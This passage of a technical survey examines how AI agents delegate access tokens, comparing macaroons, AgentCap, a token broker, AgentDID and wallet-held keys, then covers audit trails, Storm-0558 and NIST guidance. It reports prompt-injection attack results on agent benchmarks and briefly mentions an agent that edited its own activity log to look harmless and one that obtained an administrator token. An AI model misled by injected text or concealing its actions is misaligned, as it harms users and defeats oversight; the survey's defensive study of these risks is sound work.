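Without asking anyone, the lead agent has made a token that the server accepts. But *s0* works only as a key for tokens that begin with "offsite-81", and none of them can permit more than the lead agent's own token. The agent would need *K* to reach another folder. Someone who steals the lead agent's macaroon therefore gains no extra access by deriving others from it.

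The root key is much more dangerous because, as with a JWT signed with a shared secret, any service that can check a macaroon can also mint an unrestricted one. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that minted a macaroon can verify it. If ten services shared *K*, an intruder in any one of them could mint tokens for all ten.

CAPMAS deals with this by keeping the root key in the company's central identity service. An agent can pass on a narrower token without contacting that service, but any service that receives a token must send it there to be checked. In tests, Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than exchanging a token through the issuer, and that it halved the delay from delegation.

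Public-key signatures avoid sharing the root key. Biscuit, a newer token format, puts each set of restrictions in a separately signed block, and *Vouchsafe* (2026) notes that a service can check the blocks offline. Veski and colleagues rejected Biscuit because its cryptography is slower and its tokens are longer. These drawbacks may matter for agents that exchange many small messages, but a company with many services would probably do better to accept them than to share a minting key among its services.

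### What the issuer loses sight of

When the lead agent asks the issuer for a token, the issuer can look up the helper in the registry, refuse the request and record its decision. If the lead agent derives the token itself, the issuer can do none of this. It also cannot count the derived tokens in circulation, because unused ones never reach it. The caveats list a token's restrictions, but not who added each one. The helper can also pass its macaroon to a third agent, since an ordinary macaroon is a bearer token. Tying the token to the helper's own key would prevent that, but each helper would then need a key.

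A lead agent may also choose badly. The rule for derived tokens stops it from passing on more access than it has, but still lets it pass on all of that access. A lead agent misled by a malicious document could hand *s0* itself to the helper. Veski and colleagues accept that macaroons alone do not enforce least privilege. In CAPMAS, the central service therefore sets an upper limit on permissions before any agent starts work. It compares the user's question with descriptions of all the available permissions and puts only the closest matches in the first token. For the question "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?", the closest matches would be permissions to read project records and staff records.

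This matching took less than 20 milliseconds and found every needed permission about 90% of the time, in tests that included a system with over 3,100 operations. It removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with all the user's rights. In the remaining 10% or so of cases, agents would presumably lack a permission they needed. CAPMAS also assumes that each agent's ordinary program code can be trusted, even if its model cannot.

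*AIP* (2026), a competing design for agent identity, describes macaroons as suitable for simple narrowing inside one organisation where all the verifiers trust one another. That seems about right, because between organisations an issuer would have to either share its root key or verify its tokens for every outside service that received one.

### AgentCap lets agents share access but not redefine it

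A more cautious design lets agents derive tokens only for access that an issuer has already chosen. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a policy engine outside the agent issues a signed token for one action on one resource. The token has a budget (the number of calls it allows), an expiry time and a limit on further delegation. A gateway checks the token before every tool call.

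Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers allowed. For a child token, marked with a prime, to be valid, all of these must hold:

```
a′ = a    r′ = r    b′ ≤ b    e′ ≤ e    d′ < d
```

Suppose the lead agent's token allows four reads of `venues.txt` within 30 seconds and two further handovers. The lead agent could give the helper a token for one read within 20 seconds and one further handover. If the helper then delegated to another agent, that agent's token could not allow any further handovers. The number of handovers allowed must fall at every step, so no chain can continue indefinitely.

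If the action and resource stay the same, the gateway does not have to decide whether one permission is narrower than another, which is difficult because it depends on what the permissions mean. A server can easily check that one folder contains another, but it is less clear whether permission to hold a hotel room is narrower than permission to book a cheaper one. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, instead represents permissions as sets, so a verifier can check whether one set contains another.

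Under AgentCap's rule, however, an agent with a token for the whole planning folder cannot derive one for `venues.txt`. The lead agent must first ask the policy engine for a one-file token, which it can then delegate. The policy engine therefore sets what each token gives access to, and agents can only choose, within limits, which other agents to share it with.

Each agent signs the tokens it delegates. The gateway follows the chain from the helper's token back to the one issued by the policy engine. At each link, it checks the signature, compares the token's permissions with those of the token it came from, and checks whether anyone has revoked the link. An agent could sign a token that wasn't derived from an existing one, but the gateway would reject it because the chain would not end at the policy engine. The company's policy also lists which types of agent may delegate to which others.

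### What AgentCap's experiments tested

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent, two benchmarks that measure whether malicious text can make an agent take harmful actions. The table gives the results with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
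|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 74.1% and 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 73.0% and 65.4% |

Narrowing tokens between agents probably had little to do with these large reductions. Much of the protection came from checks on individual calls. For example, AgentCap rejects a payment if the recipient's name came only from an untrusted document and not from the user.

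Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o, partly because the policies had gaps. Some of these attacks put malicious values in arguments the policies did not protect, or delivered them through fields the policies had not marked as untrusted. Others only tried to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules for particular attacks, which makes the results more credible. But a company would have to write its policies without knowing every task in advance, and might make more mistakes. Even with policies written for known tasks, AgentCap lowered the completion rate on tasks without attacks by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between the figures may be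 due to chance.

The evidence on delegation comes from separate, constructed scenarios. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session. This is good evidence that the program follows its own rule in those cases, but it does not show how well the rule suits real groups of agents or how often they would need a kind of narrowing that the rule forbids. Speed does not seem to be a problem, since operations on a three-step chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

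### A 160-line broker against four attacks

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested asking an issuer for each new token, using a broker they wrote in about 160 lines of Python. At every handover, the lead agent asks the broker for a short-lived token limited to the helper's task and tied to the helper's workload identity. Every tool call also goes through the broker. The helper cannot narrow the token itself, and only the agent named in a token can ask to delegate it.

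They compared this with a "default runtime" they also wrote. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes the same token to helpers and tools, and lets the model decide whether an action is allowed. They tested both systems against four attacks.

| Attack | What happens | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Malicious text makes an agent use its access for the attacker | Succeeded | Blocked |
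| Theft and replay | An attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Privilege escalation | Malicious text makes an agent seek access its task does not need | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Compromised helper | An attacker controls a helper with too much access | Succeeded | Blocked |

Dantuluri and Sundi built the default runtime without any check outside the model and assumed that the attacker controlled the model, so its failure was almost inevitable. Its value as a comparison depends on whether real agent frameworks behave the same way. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three frameworks and read MCP's authorization rules.

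Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and found that its default settings allowed calls outside the agent's task. They also cite an independent study that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph's missing checks. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. None of the three frameworks had built-in limits on delegation, though none is presented as an authorization system. The MCP rules gave partial protection against replay, because each token names the server it is for, but they did not provide for narrowing a token at each handover.

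The broker's success shows that a short program can enforce these limits without relying on the model. It resisted 11 further attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use a token derived from a revoked one. But the same two people chose the attacks, wrote both systems and judged the outcome. They used no live model, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the code, so nobody else can currently repeat the experiment.

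The broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but this result adds little because nobody should expect to guess an HMAC signature in that many attempts. A compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions under the broker and all 8,100 under the default runtime, but the 1.5 only reflects how small the delegated tasks were. Dantuluri and Sundi reasonably put more weight on the finding that the number of actions the helper can reach under the broker stays the same as the company adds tools.

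In the confused deputy case, "blocked" means only that the agent could not exceed its token's permissions. As with CB4A, a misled agent could still misuse an action that its token permits. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity succeeded with a stolen token, as Dantuluri and Sundi had expected. The broker's reliability is therefore limited by that of the system that identifies each program.

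A token exchange took about 5 microseconds on a laptop. That figure excludes the network delay to a separate issuer, which Veski and colleagues wanted to avoid. A model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond, so one extra call per handover would rarely be noticeable. The extra calls could become a burden when one request starts hundreds of agents, or when the issuer is in another company.

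### The case for agents that hold their own keys

A serious objection to all these designs is that they leave a central service with a powerful key. An issuer that can mint tokens in any agent's name can impersonate every agent, and so can anyone who steals its signing key, as happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face. If agents must ask the issuer for every new token, the requests also reveal which agents work together, for whom and when. People who worry about this would prefer each agent to have its own secret key, which the issuer never receives.

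*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that no single company's registry can easily recognise all agents, because they start on demand and move between platforms. Its system gives each agent a decentralised identifier (DID), a name with a public record of the keys that control it. The system anchors this record on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared database that no single company runs.

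An agent's owner, called the controller, makes two key pairs. The administrative key controls changes to the public record, and the agent uses the operational key for its daily work. The agent then asks issuers to confirm claims about it, such as who created it, which model it runs and which tools it can use. If an issuer is satisfied, it signs a credential containing the claim.

To check this identity, another agent sends a random number, and the first agent signs it together with its credentials. The verifier looks up the public key, checks the signature and compares each credential's issuer against its own list of trusted issuers.

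Making a key pair is therefore different from issuing a claim that others trust. Any program can make a key pair without asking anyone. The helper could create a key and sign the statement "I may edit the planning folder", but the file server would have no reason to accept it. AgentDID decentralises the keys and lets verifiers choose which issuers to trust, but it does not let agents certify themselves, so it is compatible with the rule that agents should not mint their own permissions.

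This arrangement only partly protects agents from impersonation. An issuer cannot sign as the agent's DID, but it could give an impostor's DID the same claims. A verifier that looks for "the company's booking agent" rather than a particular DID would accept either. The controller can also use the administrative key to replace the operational one and then act as the agent. AgentDID spreads trust among several parties, which limits what any one of them can do, but an agent still depends on them.

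The cost may be a problem for short-lived helpers. Registration took about 15 seconds on a test version of Ethereum, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it would cost 88 cents on the real network. A company that registered 1,000 copies of an agent each day would pay about $880 daily. Checking an identity took another 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. These times stayed steady up to 50 simultaneous pairs, which is far fewer than the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind.

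### A signing key that the model cannot reach

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, 2026) proposes a chain of signed tokens that begins with the user. In its example, a user who wants a holiday in Paris signs a token that lets a coordinating agent, Atlas, arrange the trip within a $5,000 budget. Atlas then signs a narrower token that lets a flight agent, Skyway, search for and hold tickets up to $1,500. When the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding reservations and issues new ones for booking them.

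An airline that receives Skyway's token checks the whole chain of delegations back to the user. Each delegation must keep or tighten the limits of the one before. This requires no central issuer, but the airline must already know the user's public key.

Atlas makes tokens here, so its signing key must be inside the agent. Subramanian and Sengupta place the keys in a wallet, a separate module that the model cannot read. They require that a language model be unable to generate valid tokens by guessing the signing secrets. The model can request a signature, but the wallet applies its own rules before signing, and changes to those rules should need confirmation on another channel.

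Even in this argument for self-held keys, the model does not hold the key, which greatly reduces the chance that a malicious message could extract it. A misled Atlas might still send the wallet a bad delegation to a dishonest hotel agent, and the wallet might sign it. The damage would stay within the user's original grant, provided that every service checked the chain properly. The design is only a proposal, and Subramanian and Sengupta report no experiments on how well a wallet resists such requests.

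### Revocation, privacy and offline use

The designs place different burdens on the issuer, the agents and the services that receive tokens.

| | Macaroon narrowed by an agent | New token from an issuer | AgentCap | Chain signed with agents' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The server blocks the original identifier or requires fresh proof | The broker refuses the token and its children | The gateway checks every link | Services check every link online, or tokens expire quickly |
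| Who can follow an agent's activity | The service that checks its tokens | The issuer, at every handover | The policy engine and the gateway | Services that compare identifiers |
| Use without a connection to the issuer | Narrowing works, but checking needs the root key | No new tokens | Signature checks work, but budgets need current records | Possible, if nobody needs prompt revocation |

Offline use conflicts with revocation, as it did for Dana's calendar token. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation in a purely offline system "extremely hard or even impossible". They suggest five-minute tokens as one compromise, but think an online check is worth the delay in most cases. That seems right for any action harder to undo than reading a file.

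If the file server blocks "offsite-81", it cancels the lead agent's macaroon and every token derived from it. To cancel only the helper's access, the server can reject any chain that passes through *s2*. This works even if the helper has since added more caveats, because the server recalculates all the intermediate signatures. Two helpers with identical caveats would have the same *s2*, so the lead agent should give each helper's token a unique label so that the server can revoke them separately.

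A helper that works for two lead agents is harder to handle, because cancelling one job should not end the other. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a network. If someone revokes one link, the helper keeps its access as long as another independent route leads to it. This lets the second lead agent's job continue, but someone has to maintain the network and can see from it which agents work together.

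Keeping one's own key doesn't guarantee much privacy. AgentDID gives an agent one stable identifier, so two services can easily tell that they have dealt with the same agent. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work. Subramanian and Sengupta instead give the flight and hotel services different identifiers, with proofs that reveal only the facts each service needs. The services may still match the two records if the facts are unusual enough, and an airline and a hotel would normally need the traveller's name anyway.

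Macaroons offer more limited privacy. With a third-party caveat, a server can verify that a login service has approved a user without identifying the user. However, a company investigating an incident might want to know who the user was.

### One budget, many tokens

The rules for narrowing a single token don't limit what several tokens can do together. Atlas has $5,000 to spend. If it gave four agents tokens for $5,000 each, every token would satisfy the rule that a child's budget must not exceed its parent's, but the agents could spend $20,000 between them. AgentCap's rule for call budgets has the same weakness unless the gateway also counts each child's calls against the parent's budget.

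Atlas could divide the money so that the parts add up to $5,000. Each agent could then spend its share without consulting the others, but the others couldn't use any money it saved. If Atlas were misled, it might also divide the money wrongly, and an airline that receives only Skyway's token could not detect the mistake.

A shared record of spending would catch the error, but only if the service that keeps it handles simultaneous requests correctly. Suppose $5,000 remains and two agents each ask to spend $3,000 at the same moment. If the service checks the balance for both requests before subtracting either amount, it approves both, for a total of $6,000.

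*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system that avoids this by checking the balance and reserving the money in one indivisible step, before it issues a credential. In this example, it would reserve $3,000 for one agent, leaving $2,000, and refuse the other. Each credential works once, for one exact payment. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, which offers the system, but the method does not depend on its product. They also hold that an agent is "a subject of authority, not a source of it", so its authority to spend must always come from a person or organisation.

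Bounded Agents, by Zhou and Zhang, tracks the budget and history of a whole session. Its safety result depends on a similar condition, that the system decides on requests one at a time. Both designs therefore need every payment to pass through a service, which prevents offline use and lets the service observe all the spending. Dana's lead agent can safely derive a token for reading `venues.txt` on its own, but if several helpers may also pay deposits from the same budget, a service outside the agents has to keep the total.

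## Audit trails: Storm-0558 and tokens that name the agent

Once a forged token has passed a verifier's checks, someone has to find it in the records. In the best-documented example, which involved no AI agents, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 minted tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key and used them to read government email in May and June 2023.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several sources link it to the Chinese government.

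Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. A mistake in the software that checked tokens meant that tokens signed with the consumer key could also open business and government mailboxes. By using the key and exploiting this mistake, the group could access almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

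### How a mail log exposed the forgeries

Security staff at the State Department found the intrusion with an alert they called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. The staff had listed the applications that normally opened mailboxes and written rules to flag anything unusual. On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

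The alert compared what each application was doing with what it usually did, rather than looking for forged tokens. The US agency CISA later re-enacted the mail theft without the stolen key and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating these log entries. The mail service recorded the access whether or not the token was genuine.

Microsoft at first suspected compromised devices or stolen credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the group was stealing tokens from them. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that its identity system had never issued the tokens. If investigators could have compared the tokens used with those issued, they might have known this on the first day.

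### The logs that investigators lacked

The State Department had the mail log because it paid for a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for them after the attack, but it could not supply records of earlier access because it had not collected them. The Commerce Department was first told that the group had entered its mailboxes on 21 June, but later logs moved the date of entry back to 6 June. The whole intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft published, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

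The theft of the key is still unexplained. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still had no logs showing how or when the key left its systems, so it could not be sure that it had closed the route the thieves used.

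The board recommends that cloud companies log every access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For the 2016 key, that would have meant keeping records from 2016 until at least 2025. The board also wants customers to get logs of access to their own data at no extra charge, kept for at least six months. This is sensible, but many customers would struggle to use the logs. Few organisations analysed the mail log in detail even when they had it, because it was so large.

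### Comparing tokens used with tokens issued

The board also recommends stateful tokens, which the issuer records in a database under a unique identifier. Services check the database before accepting a token. Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on such tokens as far as possible after attackers broke into the company in 2009.

The check compares the identifiers of all tokens issued with the identifiers of all tokens used. Any identifier that appears only among the used tokens needs an explanation.

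| Identifier | Issued? | Used? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Yes | Yes | Normal use |
| a2 | Yes | No | The agent never needed the token |
| a3 | Yes | Yes | Normal use |
| x9 | No | Yes | Somebody forged the token, or the issuance record is missing |

A company can run this comparison at every request, which would block x9 but requires a database lookup each time. Comparing the logs every few minutes instead takes less computation, but it finds x9 only after somebody has used it. That may be too late to prevent damage, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

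A much simpler version doesn't need a list of individual tokens. After Microsoft revoked the 2016 key, its identity system stopped using it, so *I* was empty for that key and any new token signed with it had to be a forgery. Microsoft used this to trace the group's activity. It could probably have set up a similar alarm much earlier, because the key was already not supposed to sign new tokens before it was revoked.

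The comparison fails in several situations:

- **The forger copies an identifier.** If a forged token contains a1, both sets still match. The issuer can store a hash of each whole token as well as the identifier. A forgery that reuses a1 but changes the scope would then have the wrong hash.
- **The thief uses a genuine token.** An exact copy of a1 matches in every respect. Only other evidence, such as an unusual location or a missing proof that the caller holds the right key, can expose it.
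- **Somebody misleads the issuer.** On 26 June 2026, OpenAI's package server itself signed the administrator token an agent had asked for, so an issuance record could have existed.
- **The records are incomplete.** If the service doesn't log token identifiers, there is nothing to compare. If the issuer's records arrive late, genuine tokens look forged.
- **The attacker controls the issuer's database.** They can then add x9 to it.

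The board adds that outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's login system can't use the method. It also mentions that some providers use a different safeguard, adding private data to their tokens and raising an alarm if it is missing. A forger who studied enough genuine tokens might learn to copy this data, but the alarm is useful against forgers who don't.

### One deletion in three logs

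Even a complete issuance record shows only that the issuer minted a token. Whether an auditor can tell who used the token depends on what the issuer put in it.

Suppose Dana asks her scheduling agent to tidy her calendar, and it passes the job to a clean-up agent, which deletes a meeting she wanted to keep. With the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693, this takes two exchanges. The scheduling agent first trades Dana's token and its own for one that names them both. The clean-up agent then trades that token and its own for another, which contains these fields:

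```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "cleanup-agent-3",
  "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent-7" }
}
```

Here is the same deletion in the calendar's log under three arrangements:

```
Shared key:     14:02  delete  meeting-5521  key=office-tools
User's token:   14:02  delete  meeting-5521  user=dana
Full token:     14:02  delete  meeting-5521  user=dana
                agent=cleanup-agent-3  asked-by=scheduling-agent-7
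```

With the shared key, any program that had it could have deleted the meeting. With Dana's own token, the log records the deletion as Dana's, and she may have trouble proving that she didn't do it. With the full token, investigators can see which agent to stop and which other agent to examine.

Even the third entry doesn't show whether Dana wanted this meeting deleted, whether the scheduling agent passed on her request correctly, or whether a malicious invitation misled either agent. Its accuracy also depends on the agents exchanging tokens properly. If the scheduling agent had lent its token to the clean-up agent, the log would name the scheduling agent as the one that deleted the meeting.

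The list of earlier agents is also limited as evidence because the last issuer signs the whole token, including the list, and the earlier agents don't sign their own entries. If the clean-up agent belongs to another company and gets its token from that company's issuer, the calendar has to trust that issuer to list the earlier agents correctly.

### Letting the user sign

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose stronger evidence of the user's decision. Their design uses three tokens:

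1. The login service signs an ID token that identifies Dana, as it does in many ordinary logins.
2. An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. Dana signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also contain an address where services report the agent's actions.

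A service checks all three before it accepts a request. Dana's signature is the main difference from token exchange, where the login service records that she delegated her authority but she doesn't sign anything. If she later denies hiring the agent, the service can produce a statement signed with her key.

This moves the risk to Dana's key. If she keeps it on the laptop where the agent runs and the agent can use it, the agent can sign its own delegations, which will look exactly like hers. A signature is better evidence when Dana keeps the key on a separate device that shows her what she is signing. Most people would also need software to manage their keys, and some would lose their keys.

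The agent ID token could also prevent mistakes about what an agent can do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that can read only text but logs in to a medical portal with credentials that don't include this limit. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and shows it all the patient's records, including a video. The agent ignores the video and writes a diagnosis, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the token had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

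South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate Dana's wishes from ordinary sentences into exact permission rules, which she then checks. The rules are easier to audit than the sentences, because software can keep every version and show which one applied when the agent acted. But Dana has to understand the rules well enough to notice a mistake.

### No common format for the chain

These approaches don't yet share a record format. Nested actor fields contain the agents' names but don't have to include what each agent was allowed to do, when it received the job or who approved it. Macaroons record restrictions but not who added them. AgentCap's chain contains signatures and budgets in its own format. An investigator whose case involves systems that use all three may have to match the records by hand.

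Several groups are working on parts of the problem, but none of the newer proposals below is a finished standard.

| Work | What it would add to the records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | The user, the current agent and earlier agents | Published standard. Microsoft Entra already issues tokens that name both user and agent |
| McGuinness's actor profile | A consistent way to describe the acting party across token formats | An individual's draft from 2026 |
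| Transaction Tokens | The context of the original authorization, carried through a chain of people and agents | A specification that NIST describes as still exploring ways to do this |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for one company's login service to vouch for a user to another company's application | An emerging standard, according to NIST |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | The user's own signature | A research proposal |

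In 2024, the board similarly asked cloud companies to link every token derived from the same login and to show the links in customers' logs, because victims of Storm-0558 couldn't see how the tokens were related. It also asked standards bodies to cover such links. If all the tokens from Dana's morning login shared one label, an investigator could find every agent that used her authority that day. Adding the label would be a useful first step even without agreement on the rest of the format.

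### What a record needs

Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility when an agent causes harm. They asked for lasting logs, clear attribution, and a distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In practice, a record would need at least the following.

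| Information | Question it helps answer | Who should record it |
|---|---|---|
| The user and every agent involved | Who acted, and for whom? | The issuer, in the token |
| The token's identifier, hash and issuer | Did the issuer really mint it? | The issuer and the service, separately |
| A label for the original login | Which other tokens came from it? | The issuer |
| The scope requested, the scope granted and the rules applied | Was the decision correct? | The issuer or broker |
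| Any approval, with the exact text the person saw | What did the person agree to? | The approval system |
| The action, the resource, the time and the result, including refusals | What happened? | The service that received the request |
| The messages and documents the agent had read | Could outside text have misled it? | The software that runs the agent |

The agent shouldn't write any of these records itself, because a misled agent could omit or invent entries. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), asks how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a way nobody can tamper with. Actions are fairly easy to verify from the service's own log, but an agent's stated intent is much weaker evidence because nobody can check it directly. What the user asked for and what the agent read beforehand are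 more reliable clues. The paper also describes plans to track these inputs so that a company can judge the risk of an action before allowing it.

The log should contain a token's identifier or hash, not the token itself. NIST warns that companies often leave usable keys and tokens in log files. Anyone who can read such a log can act as the agents whose credentials it contains.

Approval fatigue also makes approvals weaker evidence than they seem. NIST argues that careless approvals undermine accountability and non-repudiation, the assurance that a person can't credibly deny having authorized an action. Approvals would be stronger evidence in a dispute if there were fewer requests and each showed exactly what would change.

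### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who can edit the log can remove evidence. This is a realistic risk with agents too, since the agent that the UK AI Security Institute caught on GitHub edited its own earlier activity to make it look harmless.

A hash-chained log makes such edits easier to detect. Let *H* be a hash function. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with that hash. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

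```
h1 = H("start", "a1 read the calendar")
h2 = H(h1, "x9 deleted a meeting")
h3 = H(h2, "a3 read the calendar")
```

If the intruder changes "x9" to "a1" in the second entry to hide the forged token, an auditor who recalculates *h2* gets a different value from the one in the log. Removing or moving the entry also causes a mismatch.

But calculating a hash requires no secret. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can change the second entry, calculate a new *h2*, and use it to calculate a new *h3*. The altered log is then consistent. A secret key would help only if the intruder couldn't reach it, and OpenAI's package server shows how easily an attacker can obtain a key stored on the machine under attack.

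The usual solution is to regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the intruder can't change. An auditor who has the original *h3* from that system can see that the altered chain doesn't match it. If the auditor has only *h1*, the intruder can rewrite or delete everything after the first entry without being detected. A service that sends its latest hash once a minute therefore leaves about a minute's worth of entries open to undetected changes. A busy agent could take many actions in that time, so the most sensitive ones may need to wait until the separate system has confirmed the hash.

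The hash also can't restore the original text, so the company needs a copy of the log elsewhere to find out what the intruder removed. The chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the service wrote it, either. If a forged token identified its user as Dana, the log would preserve the false statement that Dana had deleted the meeting.

### The privacy cost

Records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's work also reveal a lot about its user. If Dana's agent read her medical appointments, her messages and her colleagues' complaints, the log would list them all. The shared label that helps investigators connect her tokens would also help a curious administrator track her activity through the day. Anyone who stole the log would get all this information in one place.

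South and colleagues suggest that agents could use verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that can reveal only the facts a service needs, like the proofs in Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example. This reduces central logging and makes it harder for companies to match their records, but it also leaves investigators with less evidence. Developers would also have to do extra work to provide features that ordinary login systems already have, such as revocation. South and colleagues think combining verifiable credentials with ordinary login systems will often be most practical, which is probably right for companies that already have a login system.

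Hash chains make it harder to delete personal data. If the company erases one entry at Dana's request, nobody can recalculate that entry's hash. The company can instead store the private details separately and put only their hash in the log, so that it can delete the details without changing the chain. It should add a random number to the details before hashing them, and delete the number along with the details. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as "dentist, Tuesday", and check the guess against the hash.

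A company can also keep different records for different lengths of time. Records of who accessed a signing key may need to last for years, as they should have in the Microsoft case. The full text of every message an agent read probably doesn't need to be kept that long. Deleting it after a few weeks would make an attack discovered later harder to investigate, but most of it will never be needed as evidence.

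### What NIST says, and what is binding

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026. The paper's stated purpose is to gather comments that will help decide what the project should do. It lists logging, delegation and the identification of agents as areas to explore. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

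NIST drew on the comments when it argued against letting agents use people's passwords or local accounts. This practice creates doubt about who acted, which NIST considers especially serious in finance and health care, where people may need to prove who authorized a payment or disclosure. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them.

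NIST concedes that a company has little control over which agents its customers use. It expects password sharing to continue until the secure method is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity systems. Biometric Update reports that, under these principles, each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle.

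The project's final product will be a practice guide based on demonstrations. Meanwhile, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, says it has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

None of this is binding on companies. The concept paper consists mostly of questions, the principles appeared in a blog post, and the practice guide will offer examples. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary on a related NIST programme, claims that risks from agents are becoming "a regulatory compliance obligation", but it also says that NIST's guidelines will be voluntary. Its prediction that companies may come to treat the guidance as a standard anyway is more plausible.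 A customer could also make parts of the guidance binding by writing them into a contract.

The review board's recommendations on logs and tokens are also not binding. Internet standards such as token exchange describe how to build compatible systems, but companies don't have to follow them.

Booth and colleagues also limit the project's first stage to companies' own agents, where the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They postpone one of the hardest cases, outside agents from untrusted sources. The October principles cover consumer agents too, but the demonstrations have not happened yet. If a stranger's agent asks Dana's company for a meeting room today, the company has no official guide to what evidence to demand or which records to keep.
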